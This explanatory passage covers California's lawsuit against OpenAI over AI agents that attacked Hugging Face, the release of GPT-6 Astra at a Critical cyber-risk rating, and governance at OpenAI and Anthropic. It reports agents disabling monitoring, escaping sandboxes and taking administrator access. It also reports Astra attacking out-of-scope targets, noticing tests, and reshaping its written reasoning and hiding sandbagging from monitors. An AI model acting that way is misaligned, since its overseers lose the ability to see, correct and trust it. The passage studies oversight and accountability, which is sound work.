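Bonta's more specific charge is that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He supports this charge with OpenAI's own later publications. In October, the Associated Press notes, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These publications show what OpenAI knew by the autumn, but to prove that its earlier assurances were misleading, the state will need evidence about the monitoring OpenAI had when it gave them.

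### More than 80 losses of control

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rijo reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count incidents in the same way, more than 50 remain undisclosed.

Bonta's office has used the larger figure loosely. In its press release, it calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but in the complaint the state refers to losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. A loss of control could be an agent ignoring a limit inside a sandbox or entering a foreign health database. Some incidents that stayed within OpenAI were also serious. The state alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

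The total is therefore a poor measure of harm. A forum would have to know how many outside systems the agents reached, how long each incident lasted, and how soon OpenAI noticed. Bonta's office says it has asked OpenAI detailed questions about the incidents and received no answers. The state can also seek those answers through discovery in its lawsuit.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

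California could not easily rely on SB 53, whose reporting thresholds the attack did not meet, so it turned to two older laws.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law. Despite its name, the law is not limited to disputes between competitors. It prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of these is enough:

- **Unlawful** means that the practice breaks another law. The state says that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.
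- **Unfair** is a looser standard, under which courts often weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness.
- **Fraudulent** means likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the assurances.

The second claim is public nuisance, which eight other states also allege in their suits over ChatGPT. Public nuisance covers dangers to a whole community, such as factory fumes that drift over a town. The town can sue before anyone falls ill, because the main remedy is abatement, an order to end the danger. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such tests.

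OpenAI can argue that testing dangerous models is valuable because a developer has to discover what a model can do before releasing it. It could also cite courts that have refused to expand nuisance law, such as Oklahoma's highest court, which in 2021 overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid painkillers and held that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling lawful products. But that ruling does not bind California, and Bonta is complaining about an activity that escaped from OpenAI's premises, which is closer to the factory's fumes than to the sale of a medicine.

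California is seeking civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget. Those profits would be difficult to calculate because a test earns nothing by itself. The state would have to show that weak safeguards saved OpenAI money or brought a product to market sooner.

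### How to count violations at $2,500 each

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The law sets this as a maximum, so a judge can award less. The total depends mainly on what counts as one violation. The table assumes the full amount and leaves out the unnamed defendants:

| What counts as one violation | Number | One defendant | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
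| The whole Hugging Face attack | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Each incident OpenAI made public | 27 | $67,500 | $135,000 |
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each person who received a misleading assurance, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

At the revenue Axios reported in September, OpenAI earns $400,000 in about three minutes. It would take penalties for 2,000 violations, paid in full by both defendants, to cancel the $10 million gain from early release in the earlier two-company example.

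Counting people leads to much larger penalties, and California courts have done something similar in deception cases. In a 1973 case against the Jayhill Corporation, which sold encyclopedias door to door, the state's supreme court counted one violation for each person who heard the false claims. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's surgical mesh, courts counted each misleading marketing communication as a violation, and the company's penalty was about $302 million after a 2022 appeal.

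The state would still have to establish how many people received OpenAI's assurances. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but most live outside California and few are likely to have read a statement about sandboxes. Counting all of them would produce a penalty of $2.25 trillion for each defendant, which no court would impose because the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines.

The state may therefore recover far more for what OpenAI said about its tests than for the break-ins. That gives companies a reason to be truthful, but also a reason to say less. A developer that ran equally careless tests but never described its safeguards would avoid the legal claim that could cost the most.

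Court orders could matter more than any of the smaller penalties. They would require OpenAI to improve monitoring and isolation, which costs money and may slow development, even when a competitor was about to release a model. But the orders would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors would have to take the same precautions only if they feared a similar suit or legislators required them of everyone.

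### A suit about testing that names no individual

California's suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not a decision to release one. The state accuses the company of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight" (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). California acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases, but says the company deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training.

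Removing a model's safeguards for testing can be legitimate, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses every request to try. However, a developer that removes them depends more on the barriers around the model and on the people monitoring it. If the state can prove that OpenAI knew the barriers and monitoring were inadequate, the usual reason for testing without safeguards will be a weak defence.

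The focus on testing fills a gap in other forms of oversight. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, which is too late for anyone harmed during development, and they may never publish one if they abandon the model. Competitive pressure also begins before launch, because time spent securing a test environment delays every later step.

No executive or employee is a defendant. Bonta told reporters that he rejected any attempt to shift the blame to the machines and that the responsibility lay with OpenAI, according to *Калифорния съди OpenAI*. OpenAI had described the attack as evidence that agents could take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both statements can be true, since people can be responsible for a danger they created without directing each step. But Bonta named only the company, and the state's complaint does not separate the conduct of the two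 OpenAI organisations or identify who approved the tests.

The Florida Attorney General, by contrast, named Sam Altman as a defendant in the state's suit over ChatGPT. California could still add individuals in place of the unnamed "Doe" defendants if documents show who made the decisions. Until then, the two organisations would pay any penalty, and the people who approved the tests might pay nothing.

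### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the company's reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest significantly more in its ability to intervene.

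The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support part of this reply. If several leading developers failed to contain their agents within months of one another, the problem is probably not unique to OpenAI's culture. Bonta would then need to show that OpenAI was more careless than the others, or explain why a failure common in the industry should count as putting growth before safety. No comparable count of incidents at other companies is public, so OpenAI may have had unusually many with its 80, or may only have been more open about them.

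But the reply does not rebut the individual charges. Other developers' failures cannot show that OpenAI's assurances were accurate or that it answered the state's questions. They may weaken its position, because a risk that every major developer has identified is foreseeable. The complaint about unequal treatment is a better reason to investigate the other companies than to drop the case against OpenAI.

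No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Other states, the Senate and the FTC

Other officials questioned OpenAI well before California sued. On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led a coalition of 15 states in demanding transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack in September (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A Senate inquiry can expose facts and lead to legislation, but senators cannot fine a company for careless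 testing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection and competition law, is conducting a wider investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An official confirmed the investigation at the end of September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Because the FTC is investigating several developers, it is better placed than California to find out whether OpenAI's failures were typical of the industry.

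## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model its maker rated at the highest cyber-risk level

Less than eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it considered much better at hacking than its previous model. Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI warned four weeks before the launch that Astra might reach the top of its risk scale, and confirmed two days before the launch that it had. OpenAI disclosed this risk itself, whereas the public had learned about the hurried tests of GPT-4o from a leak.

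### What "Critical" means, and what it requires

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI wrote that such a model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

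The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It lists detailed security practices for High models but has no such list for Critical ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In a broader criticism, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages.

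### From the August warning to the September release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests from the previous few days that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

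Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. It still described updating the framework as future work.

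OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The strongest evidence for the rating came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the browser's official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

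It is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule. It never halted all development. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted the large run four days before the rating. OpenAI can argue that the duty to halt began only with the rating, and that by then it had specified the safeguards a Critical model needs, both to protect against malicious users and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The rule's wording allows this reading, but it also lets the company choose when its duty to stop begins, and OpenAI announced the rating and the adequate safeguards in the same post.

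On 3 September, OpenAI began a broad release of Astra but limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released model could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but would not create exploits. OpenAI reserved more advanced help first for a small group of testers, then for vetted defenders through an access tier called Daybreak Blue.

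### Who decided, and who could have stopped it

Under the framework, OpenAI's chief executive or a person he designates makes every final release decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. In the system card, OpenAI says that "OpenAI leadership", informed by a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It does not say there whether the chief executive, Sam Altman, made the decision himself.

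The advisory group could not have stopped the release. OpenAI created it in 2023 to prepare the leadership and the board for safety decisions. The leadership appoints its members and chair to one-year terms and may decide without the group, which OpenAI said "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

OpenAI's board could have reversed the decision to release GPT-6 Astra. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review such decisions. OpenAI's public posts about Astra, from the August warning to the safety overview on launch day, do not mention what the committee did.

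### What outsiders tested

Several outside organisations tested Astra before the launch, and OpenAI published summaries of their findings in the system card on release day. Readers alarmed by a result therefore learned of it after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

Irregular, the security company that had also tested Meta's models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those failures to argue for a lower rating, so the Critical rating looks cautious.

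Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. Apollo found few cases of misbehaviour. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope in simulations and had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

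### Better behaviour, but harder to monitor

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra respected limits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was harder to supervise through its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI's monitors search this reasoning for signs of wrongdoing.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | Better |
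| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | Better |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | Better |
| Obeyed orders about how to write its reasoning (medium-length samples) | 16.1% | 60.9% | Worse |
| Monitor caught deliberate underperformance that the model had orders to hide | Nearly 100% | Under 11% | Worse |
| Showed awareness of a test in the simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% | Worse |

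Obedience is a bad result in the fourth row because a model that can change its written reasoning on request can also leave out the incriminating parts. In one test, researchers told Astra to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then gave the right answer.

OpenAI argued that Astra's better behaviour made it confident enough to release the model despite the weaker monitoring. But a model may behave well because it has detected the test, and reading its written reasoning is one of the main ways to find out. OpenAI checked for this by excluding every task in which either Astra or its predecessor mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is reassuring, but the check detects only suspicions that the model writes down, and Astra writes down less than its predecessor.

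OpenAI also had evidence that monitoring still works against obvious attacks. When researchers ordered Astra to attack the planted target, a monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught it every time. Subtle sabotage is the greater worry. OpenAI wrote that if Astra secretly underperformed in a safety test, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The monitoring failures came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade detection, so they show that Astra can evade monitoring but not that it tends to.

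Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to clarify that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. It should have included that caution on the first day, when most people were forming their view of the release.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept back

OpenAI disclosed the Critical rating, the limits on access, the decline in monitorability and several gaps in its safeguards. For example, it admitted that the system that monitors Astra for misbehaviour runs while the model works, so harm can occur before the system intervenes.

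OpenAI disclosed much less about how it weighed that hazard. The framework requires an internal Safeguards Report that assesses the remaining risk of severe harm. OpenAI published a summary but withheld the report, partly because some details could help attackers. That concern justifies withholding how an exploit works, but hardly justifies withholding roughly how large the company thought the remaining risk was. OpenAI's launch-day overview gave no such estimate. The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers concerns a similar gap.

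OpenAI also did not disclose in its posts whether anyone in the advisory group disagreed, or how much competitors influenced the decision. The group may have taken competitors into account because, under the framework, it is supposed to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, but outsiders cannot tell whether it gave this any weight.

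No public evidence shows that competition drove the timing of the release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* discusses the launch alongside recent models from Anthropic and Google, but the existence of rival models does not prove that they influenced the timing. The pauses in August suggest that OpenAI was willing to accept some delay, but they do not show how much longer it would have waited if no competitor had been close.

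The release is therefore not a proven safety compromise. OpenAI may have stretched its rule on halting development, and it had not finished the update it expected to make first. But nothing public shows that the leadership overruled its advisers.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra had done well on that measure. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI will release a model with dangerous abilities if it appears to stay within its limits, but not otherwise.

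Withholding a new version also puts only part of a company's revenue at risk, because customers can keep paying for the old one. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, which is about $5.8 billion a month. If the new version would have raised this by 2 percent, each month of delay would cost about $117 million in sales, a large sum but one the company could afford. The cost would be much higher if a competitor released a better model and customers left for good.

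The shelving weakens the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. But OpenAI had launched its flagship only weeks earlier, and a company whose products were already falling behind would find the same decision much harder.

### Does a warning entitle a company to impose a risk?

A hospital can suffer an attack planned with Astra even if nobody who works there has ever used an AI model. ChatGPT users can read about Astra and stop using it, but the hospital's patients have no say in whether they are exposed to that risk. A warning helps those at risk only if they can act on it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. A large bank could use that time to strengthen its defences, but a small clinic with old software and no security staff could do little.

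There is still a strong case for the release. The flaws Astra finds already exist, and attackers may find them with another company's model or without AI. Giving defenders the tool early lets them repair software before attackers have equally good tools, and these repairs also protect people who never use AI. OpenAI told the maintainers of the browser and an operating system about the flaws Astra found in them.

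Limited access strengthens the case for release. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed only 2.4 percent of requests to create a demonstration exploit, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92 percent. Most customers could therefore use the model for coding, science or health questions without getting much help with hacking. Release may also reduce one kind of danger, because it moves customers from a model that often went beyond its assigned task to one that seldom did.

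Defenders of the release can also point out that nobody could get consent from everyone a new technology might harm. Requiring it would rule out cars, aircraft and power stations, so the lack of universal consent does not by itself make a release wrong.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more practical test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can give way if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from road transport, and the public sets speed limits, licenses drivers and makes them carry insurance.

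Astra meets part of this test. Many people will benefit from safer software, but others may bear the losses. Suppose the release prevents 100 break-ins and makes 10 others possible. There are 90 fewer break-ins overall, but 10 victims have suffered an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The release came with no guarantee of compensation for them, and they might never be able to prove that the attacker used Astra.

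The comparison with driving is weakest on public control. OpenAI's leadership decided which risks Astra could impose on everyone else, a decision that legislators made for drivers and pedestrians. California's SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a report at release but not to obtain approval.

A warning therefore does not entitle a company to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Warning them is more respectful than concealing the risk, and it gives some of them a chance to prepare. But a company has the right to impose the risk only if the people exposed also benefit and someone with the authority to decide for them has made that decision. OpenAI has a reasonable argument that Astra brings such benefits. Its claim to that authority is much weaker, because only its own board could have overruled its chief executive.

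## Unelected decision-makers: OpenAI's board and Anthropic's prospectus

In a November 2025 interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people at a few companies making the big decisions about AI. The journalist Anderson Cooper then asked him, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He gave his discomfort as one reason why he had always argued for regulation.

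### The objection and the replies to it

Most chief executives would have to give the same answer, and usually nobody objects. Cooper's question matters more for an AI developer because a release can endanger people who never dealt with the company. Customers who dislike a company's decisions can buy elsewhere, and citizens can vote against a government, but the victim of an AI-assisted attack may have been able to do neither.

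The usual reply is that unelected people take most business decisions, subject to the law. Voters don't choose the managers of a chemical plant, but elected legislators decide what the plant may emit, inspectors can close it, and its neighbours can sue. Judges and central bankers also take important decisions, often without being elected. This reply refutes the simple version of the objection, that only elected people may take decisions that endanger others.

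However, the reply works only where legislators have set limits. When Amodei gave his interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so companies largely policed themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. California's SB 53 has since required reports, but not prior approval. Central bankers are a poor comparison for a similar reason, because elected officials appoint them to an office with defined duties, while nobody appointed Amodei to decide how much risk the public should bear.

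Elected officials may not be more careful than unelected executives. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The unelected executives wanted tighter limits than the government did. Courts have so far disagreed about a related decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeal panel upheld the designation in September.

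Critics also doubt Amodei's motives. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) argues that he wants the kind of regulation that Anthropic can afford. If so, the objection to unelected decision-makers becomes stronger, because an unelected executive would be shaping the law as well as the product. It makes more sense to demand that somebody outside the company be able to question, punish or stop its leaders than to demand that a software company's head be elected.

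### Seven mechanisms of accountability

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) considers how to hold power to account without a world electorate. It covers multinational companies as well as bodies such as the World Bank. Its definition of accountability is close to Bovens's.

Grant and Keohane's "Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics" (2005) distinguishes two views of who has the right to hold the powerful to account. Under the delegation model, the right belongs to those who entrusted them with power, and under the participation model, to those affected by that power. The World Bank does well on delegation, because governments supervise it closely, but much less well on participation, because the poor people its policies affect have little say. An AI developer is in a similar position. Shareholders entrusted its managers with their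 money, but the public can claim a say only because the company's AI systems affect it.

The table applies Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms to AI developers.

| Mechanism | Who holds the power to account | How far it reaches an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Strong over staff, but only the board stands above the chief executive |
| Supervisory | An outside body with authority over the organisation | Partial: the European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, while California mainly receives reports |
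| Fiscal | Bodies that fund the organisation | Weak: a leading developer can usually find other investors |
| Legal | Courts | Real but slow, and weakest before anyone suffers harm |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Strong, but it protects what investors and customers want |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Weak: rivals' staff criticised xAI over Grok 4 but could not penalise it |
| Public reputation | Peers and the wider public | Moderate, and stronger for a household name such as ChatGPT |

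Legal accountability has recently widened. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Moran quotes no reply from the company. Keohane (2008), in *Complex accountability and power in global governance*, recommended less adversarial contact. He applied the seven accountability mechanisms to multinational companies and found that these companies need institutional links with advocacy groups to learn of outsiders' demands in time to respond.

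Grant and Keohane also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. Accountability always works after the fact, though fear of punishment may deter a careless decision, while a check requires one body's agreement before another can act. Punishment cannot undo a catastrophe, so for the gravest risks the power to stop a release matters more than the power to punish those responsible for it. At OpenAI, the board has held the power to stop a release.

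### How OpenAI's board lost to its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it. On paper, few company boards had been as independent. The board governed a non-profit that controlled the business, investors could not vote the directors out, and the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity.

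Five days later OpenAI announced that Altman would return. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

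OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded by citing WilmerHale's findings.

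The episode shows that a legal power to dismiss an executive can be nearly useless when his staff can move to another company within days. It does not show that a board tried to stop a dangerous release and failed. Competition weakened the board directly, because if the directors had held firm, they might have controlled an organisation with almost no staff. They made this worse by explaining so little that employees and investors had no reason to take their side.

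### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both states' attorneys general oversee charities, so they could have gone to court to block the change. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, after agreeing to conditions that included these:

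- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps its power over the business's board.
- On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
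- The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board, but may attend its meetings and receive its safety information.

This is the closest Altman could come to answering Cooper's question. Voters in both states elect their attorneys general, who secured a safety check that OpenAI could not simply rewrite the next time a competitor released a model. But they could do so only because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic, which has always been a business, needed no such permission when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

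The committee's power to halt a release is also easier to use than the old board's power to fire the chief executive. Delaying one model by a month would anger some employees, but it would be much less likely than a firing to make them leave in large numbers.

Its independence is less certain. At the time of the restructuring, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the business's board. The Foundation also owned about 26 percent of the business, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would shrink the Foundation's assets. In November 2025 Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help members speak frankly, but it prevents the public from knowing whether the committee is satisfied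 with OpenAI's safeguards or simply never objects.

### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic's founders gave more of their control to an outside trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, published on 26 October 2026, describes the arrangement. A company files an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it first sells shares to the public. The filing contains the prospectus, where the company describes itself to potential investors.

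| Holder | Class of share | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through one company | F | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | One vote per share, but only 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Votes on certain limited matters |
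| Mainly strategic business partners | N | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear.

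The trust is the main internal check on the founders. It is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company, which is an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation. Because the trustees choose a majority of the board, they could in principle replace a chief executive who insisted on a reckless release.

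Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trustees look better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. If he is right, Anthropic's rules allow roughly what happened by accident at OpenAI in 2023, when the staff and the chief executive together defeated the board. The founders can defend this as protection against trustees who make a foolish mistake. But the trust would then be weakest when a release was popular inside the company, which is also when an outside check would be most useful.

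Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a cyberattack victim who owned no shares could not. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,100 shares.

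### What Anthropic told investors about risk

Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in that of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says this concern exists within the company too. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

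Anthropic also describes how a release decision could go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that new models could develop so quickly that the company would not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic might also discover some of a model's abilities only after release and have to retrain or withdraw it at considerable expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. These warnings apply to any future model, so readers cannot learn from them whether Anthropic shortened the tests of a particular one.

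Anthropic says in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. More than 80 percent of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer with such figures cannot postpone a release for long without losing sales. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. This is good evidence that Anthropic has a motive to compromise on safety, but it does not show that the company has done so.

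The prospectus's promises are more cautious than its warnings. Anthropic gives no assurance that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but Mowshowitz thinks it is unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks it plays down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

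### From the prospectus to the first day of trading

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus, so the regulator's staff could review it for nearly five months before the public saw it. The company filed an amended version with third-quarter results on 2 November and set a price range on 10 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, well above the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

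On the day of the listing, Amodei made a much firmer promise than the one Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure." He added that the listing strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve.

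The accounts partly support him. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected about $79.4 billion from the offering. Together these sums are about three times the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model for several months. A pause of several years would be far harder, because its commitments total about $895 billion.

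### Who is liable for a misleading prospectus

American securities law requires a company to tell investors about the "material" risks of buying its shares, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider significant in deciding whether to buy. The SEC does not judge whether the business is safe or wise. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

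Investors enforce the rules mainly by suing. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material falsehood or omission in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest. Directors, the executives who signed the document, and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care. Amodei is a director and the chief executive, so a serious misstatement could make him personally liable. No individual has yet had to pay in the proceedings over GPT-4o or the Hugging Face attack.

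If Anthropic had concealed a dangerous flaw and its shares fell to $60 when the flaw became known, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, the difference from the offering price. For all 980 million shares sold, the total would be about $22.5 billion, more than 22,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. In practice, the company would try to show that part of the fall had other causes, and buyers would have to prove that their shares came from the offering.

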